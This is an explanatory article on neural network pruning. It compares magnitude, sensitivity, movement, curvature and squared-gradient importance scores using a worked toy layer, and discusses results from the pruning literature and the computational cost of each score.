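# Do sensitivity and gradient-accumulation scores find a neural network's important parameters?

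## Pruning and three meanings of an "important" parameter

A neural network uses a long chain of additions and multiplications to turn an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. Most are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and storing them at 16 bits each takes about 350 gigabytes, according to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021).

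Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its parameters to zero, or by deleting whole units or layers. Pruning methods usually give each parameter an importance score and remove the lowest-scoring ones first. Several popular scores use the gradients that training already computes. Whether these scores find the important parameters depends on what "important" means. Researchers use the word in three senses, and a parameter that is important in one sense may not be important in another.

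### One small layer, from training to retraining

Suppose a layer has four inputs and one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, where the x's are inputs and the w's are weights. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are copies of one measurement, *a*, and x₃ and x₄ are copies of another, *b*. Each measurement is +1 or −1 equally often, independently of the other, and the correct output is always 2*a* + *b*.

The loss measures how wrong the outputs are, here as the average squared difference between the output and the correct answer over the training examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A training step moves every weight a short distance against its slope, and the learning rate sets how far. Training a large network repeats this step many thousands of times, estimating the gradient from a few examples each time.

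In the small layer, the loss is zero when w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₃ + w₄ = 1. The weights on two copies of the same input always get the same gradient, so training never changes the difference between them, and the final split depends on the starting values. In this example, training ends with the weights 1, 1, 3 and −2.

The simplest score is the magnitude score, the absolute value of each weight. The layer's scores are 1, 1, 3 and 2, so pruning half of it removes the two lowest-scoring weights, w₁ and w₂. A mask, a list with a 0 for each removed weight and a 1 for each kept weight, records this decision as 0, 0, 1, 1. Multiplying the weights by the mask sets the first two to zero. The sparsity, the fraction of parameters removed, is 50%. Retraining, which many papers call "fine-tuning", then continues training the surviving weights while holding the others at zero.

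In this case retraining can't help, because the layer no longer receives *a*. Its output is *b* and the loss is 4, which no values of w₃ and w₄ can lower.

### Three questions behind one word

A weight w₁ can be unimportant in three senses. The loss may barely rise when w₁ alone is set to zero. Or the loss may barely rise when w₁ is set to zero along with many other weights. Or the network may reach good accuracy when it is retrained without w₁. The first two senses concern the rise in loss measured before any retraining.

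Setting one weight at a time to zero raises the loss by 1 for w₁, 1 for w₂, 9 for w₃ and 4 for w₄. Pruning the two weights with the smallest individual increases would remove w₁ and w₂, the same pair that the magnitude score selects. The table gives the result of zeroing every possible pair.

| Weights removed | Sum of the single removal costs | Loss right after removal | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
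| w₁ and w₂ | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| w₃ and w₄ | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| w₄ and either w₁ or w₂ | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| w₃ and either w₁ or w₂ | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Removing w₁ and w₂ together increases the loss by twice the sum of the increases from removing each alone, because each supplied half of the same signal. Removing w₃ and w₄ together increases it by only 1, although their separate increases add up to 13, because the two weights mostly cancel each other. If the layer will be used without retraining, w₃ and w₄ are the best pair to remove. With retraining, the best choice is any pair whose removal leaves one copy of *a* and one copy of *b*, including the pairs in the table whose removal increases the loss most. At a learning rate of 0.25, each retraining step cuts the loss to a quarter, from 10 to 2.5 to 0.625 and on towards zero.

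### The three answers in real networks

Occasionally one weight matters a great deal by itself. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set to zero just one of the roughly seven billion weights in the language model Mistral-7B. The model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test with four-choice questions, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing gives.

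Removing a single unit usually has an effect too small to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed units one at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with 250,880 feed-forward units. The median change in loss was 0.000024, while rounding error alone produces changes of about 0.0001. For 50 groups of 100 units, Mishra then compared the sum of the single effects with the effect of removing the whole group. The sums predicted a fall in loss for all 50 groups, but removing the groups raised the loss in 90% of them. Mishra attributes the mismatch to effects that cancel. Because most single effects are smaller than the rounding error, some of the mismatch may also be accumulated measurement error. Under either explanation, adding up unit-level scores did not reliably predict the effect of removing a group.

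Redundant parts produce the opposite error, in which each part looks dispensable but the group is essential. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer networks to sort lists of numbers and tested them on lists longer than any in training. Ye identified components that had large gradients but did little harm when removed. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In one of the ten training runs, the single removals slightly improved accuracy, while the joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye's headline ratio of 14 compares the joint loss with the loss from one component, so it overstates how far the joint loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses. The joint loss would be about seven times that sum if each group held two components, the number Ye gives for the main removal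 tests.

Testing every set of parameters would avoid the problem, but there are too many sets. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, point out that the image classifier VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps (the outputs of its individual filters), which makes 2 to the power 4,224 possible subsets. They instead ranked the maps by how much the loss changed when each was removed alone, a ranking they call the oracle, and removed maps in that order. Removing some maps lowered the loss. Starting with those maps gave worse accuracy than starting with the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction, because the large changes accumulated. An experiment in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) showed a similar effect that grew with training. After about 1,000 training steps, removing a group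 of weights began to raise the loss, even though removing any one of them alone lowered it.

Retraining weakens the link further. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) removed 95.6% of the weights from an 18-layer image classifier. Pruning by magnitude raised the error rate by 74 percentage points, while pruning by a score built from gradient and curvature raised it by 21. After retraining, both networks had error rates 0.2 points higher than the original. Across all their runs on this network, the rank correlation between the rise in loss from pruning and the increase in error after retraining was 0.20, compared with 0.67 on a much smaller network that reads handwritten digits.

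Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) tested the same link on a larger scale in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, for which they trained 37,000 models. For each of three standard image classifiers, they sampled many random ways to remove half the filters in every layer, and retrained the network after each removal. If a low loss after removal predicted high accuracy after retraining, the correlation between the two would be clearly negative. They measured 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19. On a toy network small enough for them to try every choice, the correlation was between −0.5 and −0.6 when they removed half of one layer, but only −0.14 when they removed half of three layers. In the larger networks, the "oracle" choice is only the best of a random sample, so the test gives little evidence about exceptionally good choices that the sample missed.

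The relevant meaning of "important" therefore depends on whether the network is retrained after pruning. Feng and colleagues accept that scores based on the loss beat magnitude in methods such as SparseGPT, which prune language models without retraining. In those methods, what matters is how much the loss rises when the chosen parameters are removed together. If the network is retrained, that rise is at best a weak proxy for importance.

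### What goes, and when

Pruning single weights leaves gaps scattered irregularly through the network. The computer must store the position of every surviving weight, and ordinary chips gain little speed because they are built to process dense blocks of numbers. In an example from Hoefler and colleagues, with 100 million positions and 8 bits per weight, no sparse storage format saves memory below 10% sparsity. Removing whole units, filters, attention heads (the sub-units that move information between words in a language model) or layers leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on normal hardware. However, this removes useful weights along with useless ones and makes high sparsity harder to reach.

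The size of the piece also affects how well we can measure its importance. Mishra scored the same units on two halves of the data and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.06 for single units, close to chance, and 0.78 for groups of 100.

The timing of pruning also matters. Pruning after training is the most common schedule and allows a direct comparison with the trained original, but it saves no training computation. Pruning during training saves some, but the unpruned network must still fit in memory at the start, and the score must be computed on weights that are still changing. *SPRUNN* (2026) argues for waiting because early pruning may remove weights that later updates would have made significant. Pruning at initialisation, before any training, could save the most computation. It also changes the meaning of the removal cost, since an untrained network makes random predictions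 and has little performance to lose. The main concern at that stage is whether the remaining network can train.

### The scores and the baselines they need

Five families of score recur in the literature. The magnitude score is the absolute value of a weight. A sensitivity score is the absolute value of weight times gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A curvature score, such as the one in Optimal Brain Damage (1990), uses second derivatives of the loss, which measure how quickly its slope changes. A movement score sums the negative of weight times gradient over training steps, so it rises when a weight moves away from zero. Squared-gradient accumulation averages the square of each parameter's gradient over training steps.

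Magnitude scores need no data or gradients. The score for a whole filter or unit is usually the sum of the absolute values or squares of its weights. Trained weights tend to cluster around zero, so a low threshold removes a large share of them while changing each one very little. However, magnitude ignores the size of the signal that a weight multiplies. If the small layer recorded *b* in units that made it 100 times larger, w₃ and w₄ would be 0.03 and −0.02. Their removal costs would still be 9 and 4, but magnitude pruning would now remove them first. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in each of five language models, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. This shows that large weights are not always important, but it doesn't test the smallest weights, which are the ones that magnitude pruning removes.

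One of the two baselines that any other score has to beat is random pruning, which removes the same number of parameters at random. A score that does no better contains no useful information about which parameters to keep. In the small layer, four of the six possible masks retrain to zero loss, so a random choice succeeds two times in three where magnitude fails. This example is contrived, but something similar happens in practice. On VGG19, one of the three classifiers that Feng and colleagues tested, 71.2% of the random masks finished with better accuracy than the mask with the lowest loss after removal. On the other two networks, only 25.3% and 36.9% did, so the low-loss mask was better than a typical random one.

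A random baseline is fair only if it matches the score's mask in overall sparsity, in the fraction of weights removed from each layer, and in how network size is measured. In Laurent and colleagues' experiments, random removal across the whole network at 95.6% sparsity left both of the larger classifiers impossible to retrain. Feng and colleagues made a far milder cut, removing half of the filters in each layer. The fraction removed from each layer matters because a score might succeed only by sparing the right layers. The measure of size also affects the comparison. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned the image classifier AlexNet, their gradient-based score beat random removal by 1 to 10 percentage points at an equal number of feature maps, but by only 0 to 4 points at equal computation.

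Magnitude is the second baseline because it takes almost no computation. A score that needs data and extra passes through the network is worth using only if it does better than magnitude. It did not in the 18-layer classifier above, where pruning with either kind of score ended 0.2 points from the original. The difference was large when Mishra removed 40 of the 336 attention heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ranking by magnitude left 1.2% accuracy on school mathematics problems, whereas ranking by the measured loss from removal kept about half of the original 63%.

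### Over-parameterisation

A network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data or do the task. The small layer has four weights but needs only two. Many settings of the weights therefore give zero loss, and most masks that remove half the weights leave a layer that can recover completely.

This makes a good result after pruning hard to interpret. The score may have found the dispensable weights, or so many weights may have been dispensable that almost any choice would have worked once retraining repaired the remaining damage. Laurent and colleagues tested several scores on one classifier. At 89.3% sparsity, the network still had enough capacity to recover its original performance after retraining. At 98.6%, every score they tried produced a network that performed no better than chance. Good scores can be told apart from bad ones only at sparsities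 between these extremes.

Mishra handled this by removing heads in small steps until accuracy fell to half its original value and comparing scores at that point. A comparison was valid only if the accuracy curve included a point between 25% and 50% of the original. For the smaller models, accuracy fell so steeply that a coarse sweep skipped this range, and Mishra had to repeat the sweep one head at a time.

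## How the scores are calculated and what they cost

Measuring exactly how much removing each weight changes the loss means setting each one to zero in turn and recording the loss. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) state in *SNIP* that this takes m + 1 forward passes (runs of the data from input to loss) for a network with m weights, one for the intact network and one for each removal.

The exact procedure is impractical for a modern network. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has about 7.5 billion parameters, and a forward pass on 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 1.79 trillion arithmetic operations, according to *GradPruner* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2026). Running one forward pass per parameter would therefore take about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At a thousand trillion operations per second, a processor would need about five months to calculate scores based on one short passage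 of text. A hundred passages would take more than 40 years.

Scoring whole filters takes fewer evaluations than scoring individual weights, and Molchanov and colleagues needed 4,224 to compute the oracle ranking for VGG-16. But removing a filter changes the importance of those that remain. Recomputing the ranking after every removal, until half the filters were gone, would take about 6.7 million evaluations. This would still be a greedy search, which picks the best next removal and never reconsiders earlier ones. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) compared greedy search with a search over every combination, on the 16-filter first layer of a small image classifier. To choose eight filters to remove from such a layer, the full search must test 12,870 combinations. It did little better than greedy search when few filters were removed.

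Gradient-based scores replace all these runs with a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the layers, applying the chain rule at each one, and produces the gradients for all the weights together. This takes a small multiple of the time of a forward pass, however many weights there are. It also needs more memory than a forward pass alone, because the computer has to store the signals inside every layer until the backward pass has used them.

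Gradients have also replaced forward passes in related problems. One method for simplifying the weight matrices of language models originally tested each matrix in turn with forward passes over a full dataset. *Efficient LLM Adaptation Using a Single Gradient Step on 100 Samples* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) replaced that search with a gradient.

### SNIP: a switch on every connection

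Lee and colleagues prune at initialisation. They multiply each weight w by an imaginary switch c, which is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is removed. Changing one switch from 1 to 0 and measuring the change in loss repeats the exact procedure. The shortcut lets c take values in between and measures how fast the loss changes as c starts to fall from 1. One backward pass gives this rate for every switch.

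At c = 1, the rate ∂L/∂c equals the weight times its gradient. The network uses the weight u = c × w, and the loss L depends on c only through u, so the chain rule gives ∂L/∂c = ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂c. The factor ∂u/∂c is w. When c = 1, u equals w, so ∂L/∂u is the ordinary gradient g and ∂L/∂c = g × w.

If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, turning its switch down by 1% lowers the weight by 0.005 and the loss by 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. Turning the switch off completely is a change 100 times as large, so the predicted fall in loss is 0.1, which equals g × w. The prediction is exact only if the loss follows a straight line from the current weight to zero.

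The gradient alone measures how the loss changes when every weight moves by the same small amount. Removing a weight sets it to zero, which moves a weight of 5 much further than a weight of 0.001. Multiplying the gradient by the weight w accounts for that distance.

The final score is the absolute value of g × w, divided by the sum of those values over the whole network. The division does not change the order. Because of the absolute value, a connection whose removal would lower the loss ranks as high as one whose removal would raise it by the same amount. Lee and colleagues argue that both strongly influence the loss, so the network should keep them and let training adjust them. This makes sense before training, when a weight that increases the loss may only need a different value. In a finished network that nobody will retrain, using the absolute value protects weights that increase the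 loss.

The algorithm initialises the network, draws one batch of training examples (100 handwritten digits or 128 small photographs in Lee and colleagues' experiments), and runs one forward and one backward pass. It then ranks all the scores together, keeps as many of the top connections as the target sparsity allows, and trains the remaining network in the usual way. Because the ranking covers all layers at once, the scores also determine the layer proportions, the fraction of weights that each layer loses. The scale of the starting weights affects these proportions because w is part of the score, so Lee and colleagues recommend a standard kind of initialisation that keeps the variance of the signal the same from layer to layer.

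### Molchanov and colleagues: averages over minibatches

A gradient from one batch is noisy, and near the end of training, gradients from different batches point in opposite directions and cancel when averaged. Suppose weight times gradient is +0.2 on one batch and −0.2 on the next. The average is zero, which makes the weight look unimportant, but the average of the squares is 0.04.

The 2016 and 2019 methods both discard the sign before averaging over the data. In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues scored each feature map by multiplying each value in the map by the gradient of the loss with respect to that value, averaging the products over all positions in the map, and taking the absolute value. They did this for each example separately and then averaged over the batch. The scale of the raw scores varied with the depth of the layer, so they divided each score by the square root of the sum of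 squared scores in its layer. An optional penalty lowered the scores of maps that need a lot of computation, so that those maps were removed sooner.

The 2019 version needs only the weights and the gradients that training already produces. It scores a weight by (g × w)², and a filter by combining the scores of its weights. If a filter has two weights whose products g × w are +0.3 and −0.3, adding the products and then squaring gives 0, while squaring first gives 0.18. Adding first better matches the effect of removing the whole filter, because the two weights' effects offset each other. However, Molchanov and colleagues found that on large groups of weights, adding first correlated very weakly with the measured effect of removal, because the average gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges. They squared first when they scored a filter directly from its weights. In other experiments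 they placed a switch on the filter's whole output, much like SNIP's switch on a connection, and the derivative for that switch automatically adds the products.

Scoring and fine-tuning run together:

1. Fine-tune with a small learning rate, and compute the scores on every minibatch from the same gradients.
2. After 10 minibatches for small images, or 30 minibatches of 256 for the large ImageNet photo collection, average the scores.
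3. Blend the result with the scores from earlier rounds, using a running average with a coefficient of 0.9.
4. Remove the lowest-scoring filters, usually about 2% of the original number, and repeat.

At that rate, removing 30% of the filters takes 15 rounds, or 450 minibatches on ImageNet. The same minibatches are used for fine-tuning, so the scores require almost no extra computation.

### Movement pruning: scores that learn

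*Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020) starts from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning BERT for a specific task barely changes its weights, so a magnitude score mostly reflects the earlier training. The method gives each weight matrix W a matrix S of the same shape, which holds one score per weight, and trains both.

At each step, the method builds a mask M that keeps the weights whose scores are in the top v percent. The forward pass uses only those weights, so each output of the layer is the sum of W × M × x over its inputs x.

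Gradient descent can't train the scores directly. A small change in a score usually leaves the ranking unchanged, and so the mask and the loss too, which means the slope of the loss with respect to the score is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator avoids this by treating each mask entry as if it were the score itself, but only in the backward pass. The score's gradient is then the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, times W, times x. The weight's own gradient, g, is the same expression with M in place of W. For a kept weight M is 1, so the score's gradient is g × w, the same product as in SNIP.

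Gradient descent subtracts this product from the score at every step. If scores start at zero, then after T steps

S = −α × (g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_T w_T),

where the subscripts number the steps and α is the learning rate for the scores. Here the sign stays. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 is about to grow, and its score rises by 0.1α. A weight of −0.5 with a gradient of +0.2 is about to become more negative, and its score also rises by 0.1α. A weight that is shrinking towards zero loses score, however large it is.

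The score's gradient does not include the mask, so the score of a weight that is out of the network keeps changing, and the weight can return. The weight itself gets no gradient while it is out, so at those steps the g in the sum must be the gradient the weight would have if it were present. The compact formula doesn't show this because Sanh and colleagues leave the mask out of the derivation for simplicity.

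The method raises the sparsity gradually, along a cubic curve that is steep at first. With a target of 90%, the network is 78.75% sparse halfway through the increase. A "soft" variant keeps every weight whose score exceeds a threshold, instead of a fixed percentage of weights. A penalty in the loss pushes all scores down, and its strength determines how many weights are kept.

Scoring continues throughout fine-tuning, which takes 6 to 10 passes over the training data. It needs no extra forward or backward passes, but it doubles the number of trainable values. For BERT's 84 million parameters, the scores take about 336 megabytes at 32 bits each. The final mask exists only when fine-tuning ends, so the method produces a small model but doesn't reduce the resources needed for training.

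### GradPruner: squared gradients from the first steps

GradPruner is meant to save training time as well, by scoring early and removing whole layers. Huang and colleagues noticed that the loss drops sharply within the first 1% of fine-tuning steps, so they used the gradients from those steps to estimate which parts of the model matter for the new task.

The gradients are collected with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, to save memory. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product B × A is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If the short side of A and B is 8, they hold 65,536 numbers between them, 256 times fewer than W.

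Huang and colleagues run LoRA for the first 1% of the planned training steps and record the gradients of A and B at each step. They multiply the two gradients to get a matrix of the same shape as W. They call this product the simulated gradient, square each of its entries and average over the steps. A layer's score is the sum of these averages over all its weight matrices, and they remove the layers with the lowest scores. Llama's layers all have the same shape, so no layer scores higher just because it has more parameters.

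Scoring takes few steps. With 40,000 training examples, batches of 64 and three passes over the data, training takes 1,875 steps, and 1% of that is about 19. On WinoGrande, with 10,200 examples, 1% is about 5 steps. Huang and colleagues also ran a test with only 102 examples, where training takes about six steps and 1% is less than one. They do not report how many scoring steps they used in that case.

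They also checked whether early rankings match the final one by comparing the 20 highest-scoring layers at several stages with the 20 highest after full training. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so two random sets of 20 would share 12.5 layers on average, or 62.5%. Agreement above that level would show that the score is stable over time, but not that it identifies the important layers.

#### Is the simulated gradient a gradient?

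Write G for the true gradient of the loss with respect to W. The chain rule gives G × Aᵀ for the gradient of B and Bᵀ × G for the gradient of A, where the raised T means a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two gives

G × Aᵀ × Bᵀ × G = G × (B × A)ᵀ × G.

The simulated gradient contains G twice, with the current LoRA adjustment in between, and does not equal G. LoRA usually starts with B at zero so that the adapted model is initially identical to the original. The gradient of A is then zero at the first step, which makes the whole simulated gradient zero, however steep the loss is.

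For example, suppose the true gradient of a 2×2 matrix is 3 for the top-left weight, 1 for the bottom-right weight and 0 for the other two, and stays the same for two steps. Let A be (1, 1) and let B start at (0, 0), with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Weight | True gradient | Simulated, step 1 | Simulated, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | −2.7 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
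| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

At step 2, the bottom-right weight has the smallest simulated gradient of the four weights, although it is one of only two whose actual gradient is not zero. The simulated gradients also have the wrong signs, but squaring removes the signs.

Adding up scores over whole layers hides many errors of this kind, and a layer with steep gradients will still tend to score highly, but the scale is distorted. Huang and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser whose early steps are roughly the same size whether the gradient is large or small. If one layer has gradients twice as large as another and their adjustments B × A are similar, its score will be about 16 times as high, where a true squared gradient would make it 4 times. That alone would not reorder the layers, but differences in B × A between layers could. Multiplying B's gradient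 by A itself would be a better substitute at the start, because while B is zero the product gives the direction in which the next plain gradient step moves the full matrix. It would still not recover G, since the thin matrices don't carry enough information.

The version that Huang and colleagues posted on 27 January 2026 also contains a misprint. Its equation and pseudocode both multiply the gradient of B by itself, but the text describes multiplying the gradients of A and B, which is the only reading that gives a matrix of the right shape. The name "simulated gradient" overstates what the calculation produces. GradPruner's results are evidence about a layer score built from LoRA gradients, but provide little evidence about squared gradients of the full weights.

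#### What happens to the removed layers

Removing 10 layers from Llama 3.1 8B did little harm, but removing more quickly lowered accuracy. To go further, Huang and colleagues merge some removed layers into the nearest earlier layer that stays. They take the 20% of entries in the removed layer with the highest scores and merge those that have the same sign as the matching entry in the remaining layer. The final setting removes 13 layers, about 40% of the parameters, and merges three of the 13. The paper's main text adds the matching entries, so 0.04 and 0.02 become 0.06, but its appendix averages them, which gives 0.03.

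### Four weights, five rankings

The scores are all calculated from weights and gradients, but they can give completely different results. An invented example has four weights, their gradients on two successive batches, and a learning rate so small that the weights hardly change between the batches.

| Weight | Value | Gradient, batch 1 | Gradient, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
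| B | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The next table gives each weight's score. SNIP uses only batch 1, and the others use both batches. The movement column uses a learning rate of 1 for the scores. The last column uses the squared true gradients, as GradPruner would if they were available.

| Weight | Magnitude | SNIP, before normalising | Mean of (g × w)² | Movement | Mean of g² |
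|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.340 | −1.0 | 0.085 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.185 | 0.7 | 0.185 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.325 | −1.1 | 1.300 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.3 | 2.500 |
| Pair kept at 50% sparsity | A, B | B, C | A, C | B, D | C, D |

There are six possible ways to keep two of the four weights, and each of the five scores picks a different one. SNIP drops A, the largest weight, because the loss is not very sensitive to it on batch 1. Molchanov's score averages over both batches, and including batch 2 raises A's score enough to keep it. Movement drops A and C because gradient descent is pulling both towards zero. D is already nearly zero, and according to weight times gradient, removing it would barely change the loss, but it has the largest gradients and therefore the highest squared gradient.

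Squared gradients are large where training would make large changes, but they are a poor measure of how much removing a weight now would hurt the network. Using them is less odd for GradPruner than it seems, because it removes layers before most of the fine-tuning. Summing by layer can also reverse the ranking by magnitude. If A and B made up one layer and C and D another, the layer scores would be 0.27 and 3.8, and GradPruner would remove A and B, the two largest weights.

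The numbers in this example were chosen to make the scores disagree, and the scores may disagree less in real networks. The example still shows that the scores can't be treated as noisy versions of one quantity.

### Passes, stored numbers and memory

The next table lists what each score requires for a network with m weights. "Shared" means that fine-tuning would run the passes anyway.

| Score | Passes | Numbers stored besides the weights |
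|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | m + 1 forward | One score per weight |
| Magnitude | None | None |
| SNIP | 1 forward and backward, on one batch | One gradient per weight |
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2019 | 10 or 30 forward and backward per round, shared | One gradient per weight, one average per filter |
| Movement | Every fine-tuning step, shared | One gradient and one score per weight |
| GradPruner | First 1% of LoRA steps, on the full model | Gradients of the thin matrices, and one score per weight in any layer to be merged |

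For large models, memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. One 16-bit gradient for each of Llama's 7.5 billion parameters takes 15 gigabytes, as much as the weights, and the activations saved for the backward pass take up more memory. Methods that process a model in pieces can avoid holding all of this in memory at once. Li et al. (2025), in *Computation and Memory-Efficient Model Compression with Gradient Reweighting*, pruned half of Llama2-7B with 6 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what its seven billion weights would fill at 16 bits each.

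Huang and colleagues measured time and peak memory for GradPruner and several other methods, as a percentage of what the unpruned model needs. The figures below are for full fine-tuning, which trains every remaining weight. LLM-Pruner uses gradient information to remove connected groups of weights, and LaCo merges later layers into earlier ones.

| Method | Training time | Training memory | Inference time | Inference memory |
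|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GradPruner | 62.4% | 65.8% | 61.5% | 60.9% |
| LaCo | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.7% | 61.3% |
| LLM-Pruner | 78.3% | 284.4% | 67.4% | 65.3% |

Most of GradPruner's saving comes from the smaller model, not the score. The pruned Llama has 4.67 billion parameters, 62.3% of the original count, and takes almost exactly that share of the original training time. LaCo reaches the same memory use with a different method. The time column shows that the scoring phase adds very little to the total.

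The memory column needs more caution. When Huang and colleagues trained with LoRA throughout, they reported that GradPruner used 64.4% of the memory that LoRA needs on the unpruned model. That figure probably describes the training after the scoring phase. The scoring phase runs LoRA on the unpruned model, so its peak should be about 100%, unless it used smaller batches. Someone whose hardware cannot run LoRA on the full model would be unable to compute the scores.

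LLM-Pruner's 284.4% memory figure is also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues do not explain it. Computing gradients for the whole model can't account for it, because full fine-tuning of the unpruned model, the 100% baseline, does that too. A difference in numerical precision or software could produce such a gap, so the figure is weak evidence that gradient-based scores need nearly three times the memory of full fine-tuning.

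### Curvature at the price of a gradient

Curvature scores once took far more time and memory to compute than scores that use only gradients. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights. For BERT's 84 million parameters, that is about 7 × 10¹⁵ numbers, or 28 million gigabytes at 32 bits each. Optimal Brain Damage avoids most of this by using only the diagonal, the entries that pair each weight with itself, but even the diagonal can be slow to compute. In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues found that their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute scores as the method they proposed, and made the whole cycle of pruning and fine-tuning three times as slow. They noted that a better implementation might be only 50% slower. In 2019 they could not fit the calculation into memory for ImageNet.

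*What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization* (Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues, 2025) uses two estimates of the diagonal of the Hessian H, and the computation for each grows only in proportion to the number of weights. One is Hutchinson's estimator. It draws a random list z of +1s and −1s, one per weight, and computes the product of H and z, which takes about as much work as another gradient and doesn't require building H. It then multiplies the result by z, entry by entry, and averages over several draws. For example, if H has rows (4, 1) and (1, 2), then z = (1, 1) gives (5, 3) and z = (1, −1) gives (3, 1). Their average is (4, 2), exactly the diagonal of H. In a large network, a few draws give only a rough estimate, and each further draw requires another product with H.

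The other estimate, the empirical Fisher diagonal, holds the weights fixed and averages each weight's squared gradient over training examples. Squared-gradient accumulation is similar, but it squares the gradient of each batch, rather than each example, as the weights change.

From these estimates, Gollini Navarrete and colleagues build several scores. One multiplies the squared weight by the estimated curvature, as Optimal Brain Damage does. Another adds this curvature term to SNIP's product and takes the absolute value of the total, |w × g + ½w²H|. The plus sign looks like a mistake, because removing a weight changes it by −w, which makes the estimated change in loss −w × g + ½w²H. If w × g and ½w²H both equal 0.1, the printed formula gives 0.2 and the corrected one gives 0. The score that uses curvature alone does not have this problem, and it was among their best at high sparsity.

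As with SNIP, doubling the size of the network doubles the compute needed for both estimates. Hutchinson's estimator needs more compute for a network of the same size because it requires the gradient and at least one extra product with the Hessian.

### Scores without a backward pass

Some scores fall between magnitude and the gradient scores. They use only forward passes, so the computer doesn't have to save every layer's signals. *GD-FPS* (Yang, Wei and Lin, 2025) starts with the absolute value of a weight times the average size of the signal it multiplies. That product does not change when a layer's inputs are rescaled, so it avoids the error magnitude gave in the small layer.

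The full method replaces the size of the signal with its relative growth from the model's original training data to the new task, so a signal that is 50% larger on the new task contributes a factor of 0.5. This is meant to ignore signals that are strong on every kind of data. But a ratio has no units, so the score again depends on the scale of the weight, and the rescaled layer would get the wrong ranking, as before.

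Yang and colleagues compared the forward-only method with a gradient score that sums the absolute gradient of each weight over one pass through the data. The forward-only method used nearly 18 times less peak memory and ran 2.7 times faster. It needed 16.8 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 100.9 billion for the gradient score. However, it requires a sample of the original training data, which many users of a model do not have. Processing 12,800 images took 27 seconds on one graphics processor, and the result was reused for every later task.

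Its choices were also more repeatable. Across 20 random seeds, the weights it picked overlapped by more than 97%, even with batches as small as two images or with only 5% of the data. For the gradient score, the overlap fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. When gradients come from only a few batches, it helps to check how much the ranking changes with a different sample.

Yang and colleagues use their score to choose which weights to fine-tune, without removing the others. Their measurements of the computing resources it needs also apply to pruning, because the score is calculated the same way. Their accuracy results don't, because changing a weight can help with a new task even if removing it would do little harm to the network.

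## Theory: scores as estimates of the loss after removal

With SNIP's switch, weight times gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a connection starts to fade. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope, curvature and higher derivatives there. Its slope term gives the same product, so the product leaves out the effects of curvature and higher derivatives.

Take a single weight with value w. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and h the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If the weight changes by a small amount d, then

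change in loss ≈ g × d + ½ × h × d²,

plus terms in d³ and higher powers. Removing the weight sets it to zero, so d = −w and

change in loss ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w².

The absolute value of the first term is the sensitivity score, and the second term is the score from Optimal Brain Damage. Both scores therefore estimate how much removal changes the loss, but each keeps a different term.

The estimated change in loss from removing several weights at once is the sum of their individual terms plus a cross term for each pair. For weights 1 and 2, the cross term is h₁₂ × w₁ × w₂, where h₁₂ is the Hessian entry that measures how the loss's slope for one weight changes as the other changes. The scores leave out all the cross terms.

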